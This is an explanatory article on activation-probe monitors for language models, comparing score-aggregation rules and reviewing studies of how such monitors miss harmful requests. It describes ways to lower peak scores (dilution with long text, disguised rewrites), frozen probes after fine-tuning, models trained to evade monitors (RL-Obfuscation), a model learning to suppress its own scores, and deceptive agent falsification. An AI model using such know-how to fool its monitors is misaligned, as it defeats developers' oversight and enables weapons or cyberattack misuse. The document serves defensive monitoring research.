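# Evasion of activation monitors that rely on a few high-scoring tokens

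## How an activation monitor turns token scores into an alarm

An activation monitor is a safeguard for a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The monitor scores the internal numbers that the model computes while processing a text, and raises an alarm when they look like the ones that harmful requests tend to produce. Developers want such alarms mainly to catch people seeking help with weapons or cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has put monitors of this kind into user-facing versions of Gemini.

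An activation monitor scores every token (a word or word fragment), which can mean thousands of scores for one text, and it has to reduce them to a single decision. Many monitors base that decision on the few highest scores, which helps them catch one dangerous sentence in a long document. However, anything that lowers those few scores, on purpose or by accident, can let a harmful text through.

### From text to token scores

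A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each of its activations contains 8,192 numbers. An activation also carries information from earlier tokens, so "launder" produces different numbers in a question about shirts than in one about money. Anthropic describes activations as intermediate computations that are "used, then discarded".

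A probe is a small classifier that reads activations before they go to waste. Alain and Bengio, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), proposed the linear version as a tool for studying what the individual layers of a network do. Its use as an alarm came later. A linear probe is just a weighted sum. Write xₜ for the activation at token t, w for a list of weights of the same length, and b for a constant:

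zₜ = w · xₜ + b

The probe computes the token score, zₜ, by multiplying each number in the activation by its weight, adding up the products, and adding b. To find w and b, a developer runs labelled texts through the model and adjusts the weights and b until harmful texts score high and harmless ones low. The labels normally apply to whole texts, not individual tokens, so the training process determines which tokens score high. Many probes also pass the combined score through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The alarm goes off when the result exceeds a threshold.

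Probes add little computation because the model already computes its activations to write a reply, so the only extra work is the weighted sum. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates this at about 377,000 operations per token for a probe that reads every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes about 8 billion operations per token. (The probe estimate assumes 46 layers of width 4,096. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) lists 62 layers of width 5,376 for the same model, which would make it about 667,000, still far below 8 billion.) *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) reports that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter the traffic of the larger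 Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds roughly 25% to the cost of running the system.

### Rules for combining the scores

An aggregation rule is the formula that combines many token scores into one. McKenzie and colleagues define the first six rules below. The top-K mean comes from *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026). Below, n is the number of tokens in the text.

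| Rule | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | zₙ | Only the final token counts. |
| Mean | (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n | Every token counts equally. |
| Maximum | the largest zₜ | The single highest score decides. |
| Softmax-weighted | Σ pₜzₜ, with pₜ = exp(zₜ/φ) / Σ exp(zₛ/φ) | High scores count for more, and the "temperature" φ sets how much more. |
| Attention | Σ aₜ(v · xₜ), with aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σ exp(q · xₛ) | One learned list of weights, v, scores each token. Another, q, sets how much that token counts. |
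| Maximum of rolling means | the largest mₜ, where mₜ is the mean of T consecutive scores starting at token t | The highest-scoring short passage decides. |
| Top-K mean | the average of the K largest mₜ | Several short passages have to score high together. |

A peak is a token score, or the mean of a short window of scores, far above the scores in the rest of the text. A monitor is peak-based when the highest scores determine its result. Monitors that use the maximum or the maximum of rolling means are peak-based. The softmax rule approaches the maximum as φ shrinks towards zero and the mean as φ grows, so whether it is peak-based depends on φ. For the attention rule, it depends on the values learned for q. EleutherAI, an open research group, measured how widely its attention probes spread their weight over a text and found large differences between datasets. Developers also combine rules.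 The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for most of their experiments computes attention-weighted averages within ten-token windows and reports the highest one.

The top-K mean is less sensitive to a single high score. He et al. average the token scores in each 16-token window, then take the mean of the eight highest window averages. The formula allows these windows to overlap. Eight neighbouring windows, each starting one token after the last, cover only 23 tokens and share nine of them, so one extreme score among those nine can still raise all eight averages. That score has to be very high, because each window's average divides it by 16.

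Papers differ in whether they score each token before combining the results or combine the activations first, which can cause confusion. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) offers similar options (mean, maximum, last token and softmax), but all its probes except the attention probe combine the activations before scoring. With a linear probe and the mean, the order makes no difference, since the average of the weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the average. The order does matter with the maximum, because taking the largest value separately in each position of the activation vector produces a vector that may match no token in the text, in which case no single token's score decided the alarm. Results for the two kinds of "max" probe are therefore not interchangeable. Scoring first also gives the developer a heat map of which tokens scored high, a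 practical advantage that *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

### A worked example

Take an invented message, "The killer app for my new phone is a calendar", and suppose that each word is one token. A probe for violent intent might produce these scores:

| The | killer | app | for | my | new | phone | is | a | calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
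| 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The alarm threshold in this example is 4. The scores add up to 10 and their mean is 1.0, which is too low to trigger the alarm. The maximum is 8, which does trigger it. With a three-token rolling mean, the highest-scoring window is "The killer app", which averages (0 + 8 + 1)/3 = 3.0. This is much closer to the threshold than the overall mean, but still below it. The softmax rule gives about 2.9 at a temperature of 5 and almost 8 at a temperature of 1, so the temperature determines whether it triggers the alarm.

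Here the maximum raises a false alarm, because the message is harmless. But a real threat of ten tokens, with one explicit word among nine bland ones, could produce exactly the same scores. The maximum would then be right, and the mean and the rolling mean would both miss the threat. Which rule is better can't be determined from the scores alone, because it depends on what harmful and harmless texts look like.

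Changing one of the ten token scores can reverse one rule's verdict without reversing another's. If "app" scored 7 instead of 1, the best window would average 5 and the rolling mean would raise the alarm, but the overall mean would rise only to 1.6. If "killer" scored 3 instead of 8, the maximum would fall to 3 and no longer raise the alarm.

Using the same threshold for all three rules is a simplification. Means run lower than maxima, so a developer gives each rule its own threshold, chosen so that the alarm goes off on a tolerable share of harmless texts. For instance, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Limiting false alarms this way can make the monitor miss attacks. If many ordinary messages contain a word that scores 8, the threshold for the maximum has to be above 8, and the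 monitor will miss every harmful text whose highest score is below that threshold. Evading the monitor therefore only requires lowering a text's highest score to below the threshold.

### Judging a monitor of mass traffic

At a given threshold, a monitor's true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of harmful texts that set off the alarm. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful texts that the monitor misses, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that set off the alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both TPR and FPR, and plotting one against the other at every threshold gives a curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the chance that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means a perfect ranking.

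Most of that curve is useless for a service with mass traffic. OpenAI says it has more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Suppose that a billion people send one message each and that one message in 100,000 is harmful, for a total of 10,000. A monitor with a perfect TPR and an FPR of 1% would flag all of them, along with about ten million harmless ones, so 999 of every thousand alarms would be false. An FPR of 0.05% would still produce half a million false alarms, or fifty for each real one. The rate of one in 100,000 is made up, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues likewise assume that harmful inputs form a negligible fraction of real traffic.

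When choosing a threshold, Kramár and colleagues weight false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They give a much lower weight to false alarms on "hard negatives", legitimate cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks, because they consider an occasional mistake there acceptable.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss every harmful text at a low FPR. Suppose a monitor ranks 5% of harmless texts above every harmful one, perhaps because they contain alarming words, and ranks the other 95% below every harmful one. Its AUROC is 0.95, but at an FPR of 1% it detects none of the harmful texts, because the threshold is higher than all their scores. This is why papers on monitors often report the TPR at a fixed FPR, usually 1%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues consider the TPR at any single FPR too noisy and prefer a log-space AUROC, which measures the area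 under the ROC curve with the FPR on a logarithmic scale, in their case from 0.1% to 10%.

The acceptable FPR also depends on what an alarm triggers. In a cascade, a lightweight monitor screens everything and passes doubtful cases to a classifier that uses more compute, so a false alarm at the first stage wastes some compute without the user noticing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran such a cascade for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first-stage probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

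### The comparison by McKenzie and colleagues

McKenzie and colleagues published their comparison of the six rules in June 2025, and much of the later work starts from it. They looked for "high-stakes" interactions, meaning conversations in which the model's output could have substantial real-world consequences. This category is broader than misuse and includes, for example, a worried patient asking for medical advice.

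The team had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write about 8,000 short training samples, then removed those that relied most on giveaway words such as "minor" or "trivial". They tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical reports, conversations in which a model uses software tools, social media posts about mental health, and prompts that people wrote to elicit harmful behaviour. GPT-4o also labelled the test texts, and half of the texts in each dataset were high-stakes. The team trained each probe three times from different random starting points, using activations from layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B.

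The attention, softmax and mean rules did best, and performed about equally well. The last-token rule did consistently badly. The maximum and maximum-of-rolling-means rules came close to the top three on only one dataset, which consists of doctor–patient dialogues. The authors' explanation is that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, and only the top three rules take every token into account.

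The purest peak-based rules therefore did poorly in the first broad comparison. That result may not carry over to other tasks, because "high-stakes" is a more diffuse property than, say, being a request for a nerve agent, and the texts were short. He and colleagues report about 300 tokens per example in these datasets, compared with about 3,000 in the conversations about chemical and biological weapons that they study. The mean is known to work less well on long texts, because the other tokens dilute the scores of a short harmful passage. Even across other short tasks, the ranking of the rules doesn't seem to be universal. EleutherAI found that mean probes beat last-token probes on one family of datasets and lost to them on another.

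The best probe's AUROC averaged 0.916 across the six test collections. The strongest competitor was Llama 3.3 70B itself, prompted to judge each text, for which the paper's appendix gives 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. The probe came fairly close to either figure with a tiny fraction of the compute. At an FPR of 1%, however, it caught only 43% of high-stakes texts, and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. The authors conclude that neither is good enough to use alone where false alarms affect users directly, and they recommend probes as the first stage of a cascade.

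They also tried to fool their attention probe with hand-written prompts. One described someone collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and the probe classified it as high-stakes. Removing the word "emergency" reversed the classification, so one word can decide the result. This doesn't prove that the alarm rested on one token score, because deleting a word also changes the activations of every token after it, and more than one score may have changed.

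### Three ways a peak can fade

A token's score depends on the activation and the probe's weights. If the developer doesn't change the probe, a high score can fall only if the activation changes, and the activation depends on both the text and the model.

A user can change the text without changing the model by rephrasing a request, adding something around it or dropping a telling word. This needs no access to the model's internals, and it happens constantly without any intent to evade. Sources disagree about how much a determined person could achieve this way. Anthropic argues that tricking a model's output is much easier than manipulating its internal representations. McKenzie and colleagues warn that linear probes are sensitive to targeted attacks, but note that such attacks often require access to the model's internals. He and colleagues say their own evaluation doesn't fully cover attackers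 who know about the monitor and adapt to it.

A model's activations on the same text can change when its weights change. Companies retrain their models, and some let customers fine-tune them, which means training them further on the customer's own data. A probe that the developer leaves unchanged through this is called a frozen probe. Its weights were fitted to the old activations and may not suit the new ones. The developer can check by running a fixed set of harmful texts through the model before and after the training and comparing the probe's scores.

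The hardest case to notice is a model that learned in earlier training to lower its own scores under certain conditions, perhaps as an unwanted side effect. The monitor can then miss plainly harmful text even though the weights haven't changed since the developer last tested them. The developer's comparison of scores would reveal the problem only if the test texts happened to include those conditions.

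## The view that peaks are the right thing to watch

Supporters of peak-based monitors argue that one high-scoring passage should be enough to flag a text, because one harmful passage is enough to make the whole text harmful. For example, someone who pastes a software project into a chatbot and adds a single line asking how to break into the company that runs it has made a harmful request, even if thousands of lines of harmless code surround that line.

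Machine-learning researchers call this kind of problem multiple-instance learning. The label belongs to a bag of items (here, the tokens of one text), and the bag is positive if at least one item is positive. The maximum token score matches that definition directly. The mean measures average harmfulness, so it is low for a long text with one harmful line.

### How an average loses a short passage

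Suppose a harmful request contains 100 tokens that score 8 each, every other token scores 0, and the monitor raises an alarm when the mean score reaches 1. In a 400-token message, the mean is 800/400 = 2, so the alarm goes off. In a 900,000-token text, the same request produces a mean of 800/900,000, or about 0.0009. Each of the 100 tokens would have to score 9,000 to bring the mean up to 1.

A lower threshold would solve this if all harmless tokens scored 0. In practice their scores vary, and the mean for a harmless text depends slightly on its subject and style. Once these means differ by more than 0.0009, no threshold on the mean can reliably separate the harmful text from the harmless ones.

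Cunningham, Peng and colleagues ran into this problem when they built probes to detect requests about biological weapons. In a long input, they write, the signal from a small dangerous part can be "drowned by noise". They replaced the mean with the maximum of an exponential moving average (EMA), which updates a running score at every token:

EMAₜ = 0.5 · sₜ + 0.5 · EMAₜ₋₁

Here sₜ is the token score after the sigmoid function, and the final score is the highest EMA anywhere in the text. The current token has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, the one before that 1/8, and so on. An isolated spike therefore raises the EMA to only about half the spike's height, while a run of high scores raises it to nearly their full height.

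The team trained the mean and EMA probes in the same way and changed only the rule for combining the scores afterwards, so the comparison isolates the effect of that rule. The mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier in the study, which uses roughly 0.6% as much compute as the model it guards. The EMA probe scored between two classifiers that use about 2% and 9% as much.

Something similar happens in detecting made-up facts in long answers. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares several rules on three models at two length limits. The maximum had the highest average AUROC in all six conditions. On Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, its lead over the mean grew from 8.1 points at a limit of 256 tokens to 12.1 points at 1,024. The prompts and the mix of labels also differed between the two limits, so length may not account for all of that growth. With the largest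 model and the longer limit, the maximum beat a rival method by less than half a point.

### What it takes to lower a maximum

Adding enough low-scoring tokens to a text lowers its mean score, but its maximum falls below the threshold only if every token's score does. If 20 tokens in a harmful request score above the threshold, 19 of them can drop below it and the monitor will still flag the request. And since these models process text from left to right, later text can't change an earlier token's activation or score.

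Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found that adding harmless text lowered the mean score but hardly affected monitors that use the highest scores, although recalibrating the threshold made the mean monitor effective again. Their texts were far shorter than a million tokens, so this doesn't contradict the arithmetic above. Gupta and Jenner (2025), in *RL-Obfuscation*, found that models trained to evade a monitor got 59% to 82% of their harmful outputs past monitors that use a mean, up from 4% or less, while monitors that use a maximum or attention still caught nearly every harmful output that was of any use.

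The strength of this argument depends on how many telling tokens a request contains. A peak-based monitor has 20 chances to catch a request with 20 of them, but if there is only one, detection depends entirely on that token's score.

### The Gemini study

The most detailed evidence on very long texts comes from a January 2026 study by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard for a monitor to detect because they closely resemble questions from people who defend computer systems, and both resemble ordinary programming questions.

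The team trained its probes on about 3,200 short texts, and the attack prompts among them were under 10,000 tokens. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so the probes had to work on texts around a hundred times longer than those they learned from. Training on long texts was possible but 22 times as expensive, because the activations for a set of million-token prompts don't fit in the memory of the team's accelerator chips and had to be moved in and out.

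To build long harmless texts, the team took ordinary coding requests and attached openly licensed code until each prompt was close to Gemini's limit. These texts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the longest had 1.04 million. The long attacks were similar, but each contained a short harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

The team chose a single threshold for each probe using short texts and the ten-to-one weighting from the previous section (50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks). They then used that threshold in every test, including the million-token ones, even though no long texts had influenced it.

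#### The two new probes

Besides probes from earlier work, the team tested two designs of its own. Both start by passing each activation through a small neural network, which turns xₜ into a new list of numbers, yₜ. The design called MultiMax then uses several "heads", each with its own list of weights. It takes the highest score that each head produces anywhere in the text and adds these up:

score = maxₜ(v₁ · yₜ) + maxₜ(v₂ · yₜ) + … + maxₜ(v_H · yₜ)

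H is the number of heads, either 10 or 20 in the study. The other design is the rolling-means attention probe from the previous section, which the team calls its selected probe. It adapts a rule from McKenzie and colleagues, who used plain averages over 40 tokens. The attention-weighted average for each ten-token window is:

mₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ

The sums run over the ten tokens ending at token t, where vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is its attention weight. The highest mₜ in the text determines whether the monitor raises an alarm.

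The windows address a weakness of ordinary attention probes. Attention is supposed to concentrate on the important tokens, but its weights must add up to 1 across the whole text, so an important token's share shrinks as the text gets longer. Suppose one important token gets 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. It accounts for 75% of the total in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.3% in a text of a million. Inside a ten-token window, it accounts for 99.7%, however long the text is.

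#### The results

These are the error rates that Kramár and colleagues report for short and long texts:

| Probe | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms, short texts | False alarms, long texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of EMA | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention, with long texts in training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
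| MultiMax, 10 heads | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
| Rolling means in training, MultiMax in use | 8.12% | 1.73% | 0.5% | 1.85% |
| Rolling-means attention (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |

The probes perform fairly similarly on short attacks. On long ones, the mean probe missed almost all of them and the attention probe missed about seven in eight, while every peak-based probe in the table missed fewer than one in thirty. (The paper's figures show that the attention probes' problem on long texts is missed attacks, although the paper says at one point that it is too many false alarms.) The selected probe missed 3.03% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.23% of the long harmless texts, or 10 out of 812. It missed fewer long attacks than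 two language models that cost much more to run, Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.06%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (13.42%), which the team prompted to judge the same texts.

Small differences in the long-attack column don't mean much. Almost all of its percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 texts. If that is the size, the selected probe missed seven, and its true miss rate could easily be half or twice as high. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 3% and 88% or 99%.

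The linear probes allow the same comparison as in Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, but on far longer texts. Both probes use the same training method. Switching from the mean to the maximum of an EMA cut missed long attacks from 99.13% to 1.73%, but raised false alarms on long texts from 0.5% to 13.55%. The long attacks evidently still produced high scores, which the mean had diluted.

Kramár and colleagues also searched for better designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and build on the most successful versions. Starting from an attention probe, it produced about 2,500 candidates. The team examined one from early in the search and one from the end, and both take maxima across the text, much like MultiMax. The later design missed 4.76% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.72% of long harmless texts. These findings add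 some support for watching peaks, but the search used performance on some long texts as feedback, which would tend to steer it away from averages.

### Why a bare maximum overfires on long texts

Adding text can raise the maximum score but can't lower it, as long as the existing scores stay the same. This protects the monitor from dilution but also causes the false alarms. The 20-head MultiMax probe flagged 1.12% of short coding prompts and 82.14% of long ones. The long prompts were the same kind of short prompts with code attached, so the attached code must account for nearly all of the increase.

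Longer texts give harmless tokens more chances to score high by accident. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, hardly any 1,000-token texts contain such a token, but most 900,000-token texts do. These tokens probably include technical terms, since He and colleagues found that probes tend to weight such terms too heavily. A threshold that looks safe on short prompts can therefore be far too low for long ones. Raising it for all texts would make the monitor miss more short attacks.

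The number of heads seems to matter too. MultiMax adds up one maximum per head, and those maxima can come from different tokens. In a short attack, the heads probably peak together on the harmful request. In a million tokens of code, each head can peak on its own unrelated token, and the sum can pass the threshold even though no single passage looks dangerous. That would help explain why false alarms on long texts rose from 7.76% with 10 heads to 82.14% with 20. The increase may also be partly due to chance, because the MultiMax results varied a lot with the random starting point of training.

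Training made an equally large difference. A probe trained with ordinary attention and switched to MultiMax only afterwards flagged 43.97% of long harmless texts, compared with 1.85% for a probe trained with rolling means and switched in the same way. A plausible reason is that an ordinary attention probe gives most tokens almost no weight, so training does little to lower their scores. After the switch to a maximum, any one of those scores can get the text flagged. With rolling means, the attention weights add up to 1 inside every window, so training lowers scores throughout a harmless text.

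So taking a bare maximum doesn't have to raise far too many false alarms, if the probe has been trained for it. The selected probe still did slightly better on false alarms, and its windows offer some protection, because an accidental high score counts for little if its attention weight is low compared with those of its neighbours. But a token with both a high score and a high weight can still dominate its window.

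### Where the evidence is thinner

The long attacks in the study are close to ideal for a peak-based monitor, because each one has a complete harmful request in one place, surrounded by unrelated or loosely related code. The team also tested conversations in which the harmful intent emerges over several turns. The selected probe missed 26.25% of these attacks, compared with 3% of the long ones, though it still did much better than the mean probe, which missed 63.32%.

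The study also suggests that averages can work on long texts. The attention probe that had long texts in its training data missed only 1.34% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.17% of long harmless texts, about as good as the selected probe on both counts. The peak-based design did without that training, at 1/22 of the cost. That saving is a considerable advantage for a developer who has to retrain probes for every new model, but the case for peaks would weaken if training on long texts became cheap.

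The advantage of peaks disappears when the training and test texts are alike. Kramár and colleagues tested their designs on a dozen public classification tasks, such as sorting news articles and judging whether an action is ethical, using Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. The ordinary attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983, and the 10-head MultiMax probe had 0.979. They suggest that attention probes may be the best choice when a monitor's real traffic closely resembles its training data.

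The headline rates also depend on how the team weighted different mistakes. In an earlier version of the work, the team gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5 when choosing thresholds. The selected probe then flagged only 0.37% of long harmless texts, but it missed 9.96% of long attacks. Kramár and colleagues changed the weight because they thought the monitors were missing far too much. The broad pattern was the same under both settings. With the weight of 1, the mean probe missed every long attack, and the 20-head MultiMax probe still flagged 23.40% of long harmless texts.

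The selected probe did much worse on disguised attacks. The team had a language model rewrite short attack prompts to disguise them, and used an automated grader to check that Gemini's responses were still harmful. The selected probe missed 42.46% of the rewritten prompts, compared with 8.58% of ordinary short attacks. The mean probe missed 47.56% of the rewritten prompts, so using the peak score helped very little. Taking the maximum keeps surrounding text from diluting a high score, but it can't help if the rewritten prompt no longer produces a high score anywhere.

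One probe in the study, trained with attention and run with MultiMax, missed only 3.94% of the disguised attacks. But it also flagged 70.49% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security and 43.97% of long harmless texts, so it is useless on its own. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65% of the disguised attacks but raised far fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts, which is one reason to put a second classifier behind the probe.

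Kramár and colleagues say that their probing techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and adjusts to it. They cite research arguing that doing so may be impossible.

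## The view that an alarm should need evidence from many tokens

Harmful requests can cause peaks in a probe's token scores, but so can technical words in harmless texts. In April 2026, He and colleagues argued that existing probes raise false alarms because their output depends on a few high-scoring tokens. In one of their examples, a probe trained with an existing method flagged a novelist's message asking a chatbot whether "Neo-Ebola" was too obvious a name for an invented disease. The team wants probes to flag a text as harmful only when several passages indicate harm.

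### How a probe comes to rely on keywords

Since training labels apply to whole conversations, a probe with a maximum-like rule can classify a harmful conversation correctly by giving a single token a high score. The easiest word to rely on is one that occurs in many harmful conversations and few harmless ones, such as the name of a pathogen. This works well until biologists start using the system, because their harmless conversations routinely contain the same words.

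He and colleagues partly blame the aggregation rule for the false alarms. They say that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had already tried the obvious remedy of including a lot of harmless biology in the training data, and the false alarms persisted.

But probes with other rules also rely on wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that read only the last token of a prompt. These flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which include questions like how to kill a Python process (a running program). The team also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of attack prompts while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of the results as malicious. After GPT-4o rephrased these innocent requests, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes had evidently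 also used the sentence pattern as a cue. Such a pattern can spread over many tokens, so requiring evidence from many tokens may not stop probes from relying on it.

Probes sometimes detect more than the words in a prompt. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared probes with classifiers that use only the text. On XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts share alarming words, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher. But on another collection, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

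### Why false alarms matter for evasion

A developer who gets too many false alarms has to raise the threshold, which makes the monitor easier to evade. Suppose a harmful request's highest token score is 10. With a threshold of 5, an attacker has to lower that score by more than 5 to evade the monitor. If false alarms on harmless biology texts force the developer to raise the threshold to 9, lowering the score by just over 1 is enough.

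Lowering the tolerated FPR even slightly can greatly reduce how many deceptive runs a probe catches. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe that detects falsification by AI agents and has a high AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

The developer can instead accept the false alarms, but users notice them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that when Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model, the safeguards handed almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut these handovers by about 85% in the company's tests. According to Constantin, Anthropic did this by rewriting the rules for which requests its classifiers should flag, so better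 definitions can also reduce false alarms.

A second problem, which a lower threshold wouldn't solve, is that someone can change a request's keywords without changing its intent. If a probe has learned the usual vocabulary of harmful requests rather than their purpose, an unusual wording may never produce a peak in the probe's scores.

### The training method

He and colleagues start from the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which they call SWiM, for "sliding window mean". It averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens at every position:

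mₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

These averages smooth out noise. SWiM then trains on all the windows at once, with softmax weights that favour the highest-scoring ones. He and colleagues replace this step with a top-K mean, which uses only the eight highest window averages (K = 8).

Training compares the mean score of the eight highest-scoring windows with the conversation's label. It raises all eight scores on harmful conversations and lowers them on harmless ones. This is meant to keep the probe from relying on a single keyword. Performance improved when the team raised the number of windows, K, from 4 to 8 but fell at 16, which they attribute to weak or irrelevant windows entering the average.

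The last addition is a penalty on uneven scores, called segment variance regularization, or SegVar:

pₜ = σ(mₜ/2)

μ = Σ pₜmₜ / Σ pₜ

penalty = Σ pₜ(mₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which gives high-scoring windows more weight, and μ is the weighted average of all windows. The penalty measures how far the windows lie from that average. Suppose a harmless text has 100 windows, and a technical term raises the scores of 16 of them to 2 while the rest score −2. The penalty is about 3.6. If training lowers the 16 windows to −1, the penalty falls to about 0.17. It would also be low if all 100 windows scored 2, so the penalty can't replace the comparison with the label. The team multiplies the penalty by 0.01 before adding it to the rest of the training objective.

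The penalty applies only to harmless conversations. Harmful conversations often have uneven scores because most of their tokens are innocuous and the telling parts may be far apart, such as a request near the beginning and a follow-up much later. Penalising that unevenness would train the probe to lower the scores that should set off the alarm.

#### How much evidence the rule really demands

Because the windows overlap, eight high-scoring windows may not be separate pieces of evidence. Every token away from the edges of a text belongs to 16 windows, so even K = 16 wouldn't require a second high-scoring token. The benefit probably comes from training, where eight windows get equal weight and the highest can't dominate.

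Once the probe is in use, He and colleagues base the alarm on smoothed scores rather than the top-K mean. They use an exponential moving average that gives the newest value a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 in the earlier work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. In their token-by-token analysis, a text's score is its highest smoothed value, which is still a peak but a much broader one. With both kinds of smoothing, a lone spike raises the final score by about 5% of its height, whereas a run of 50 equally high tokens raises it by about 99%. The team also tried weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and performance got worse with each increase.

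### Results on biology and chemistry

The team tested the method on three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. It trained the probes for biological weapons on a set of disguised attacks. One test mixed about 7,000 attacks with 11,000 harmless conversations from WildChat. Another, Bio-Conv, used conversations about biology, some of which broke the rules. For chemical weapons, the team generated training requests in harmful and harmless versions on related topics. It then tested the probes on 895 requests from people paid or invited to attack such systems, along with harmless material such as exam questions and ordinary users' chemistry questions.

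The main measure is log-space AUROC, which amounts to an average TPR over FPRs from 0.1% to 10%, with the stretch from 0.1% to 1% counting as much as the stretch from 1% to 10%. Guessing would score about 2%, not 50%. These are the results for different training rules, in percent:

| Training rule | Biology: Llama | Biology: Qwen | Biology: Gemma | Chemistry: Llama | Chemistry: Qwen | Chemistry: Gemma |
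|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling-means attention | 56.50 | 55.23 | 73.20 | 70.11 | 68.03 | 72.41 |
| SWiM | 65.35 | 60.87 | 70.53 | 78.93 | 73.45 | 76.41 |
| Top-K mean | 78.83 | 77.72 | 82.87 | 80.96 | 75.52 | 77.60 |
| Top-K mean, penalty on harmless texts | 82.15 | 80.47 | 84.62 | 81.68 | 76.22 | 78.14 |
| Top-K mean, penalty on all texts | – | – | – | 80.95 | 74.69 | 76.95 |

In biology, replacing SWiM with the top-K mean added 12 to 17 points, and the penalty added another 2 to 3. On Llama, the full method matched a version of the model fine-tuned as a classifier (82.40%), which had 344 times as many added parameters.

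The paper's abstract gives the gain in TPR at an FPR of 1% as 35.55%. This probably means percentage points, not a relative increase, because the paper also reports the rise in log-space AUROC from 65.35 to 82.15 as a gain of 16.80%. The underlying TPRs appear only in a chart. A TPR of 40% would rise to about 76% if the gain is in points, but only to 54% if it is relative. Ordinary AUROC rose only from 97.40% to 98.21%, because it gives little weight to low FPRs.

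The gains in chemistry were much smaller. On Llama, the score rose from 78.93% to 80.96% with the top-K mean and to 81.68% with the penalty. The standard deviations across runs were between 1 and 3 points, so neither step is convincing by itself. The case is somewhat better than that suggests, because both steps helped on all three models. The full method also beat SWiM by about 3.5 points on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, so the advantage doesn't seem to disappear in larger models. (The paper's main text gives larger gains in chemistry, of 4.0, 7.9 and 1.6 points, but its results for the individual datasets average out to the figures in the table.)

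Applying the penalty to harmful texts as well as harmless ones lowered scores by 0.7 to 1.5 points. The score of the rolling-means attention probe on Gemma fell further, from 72.64% to 67.85%.

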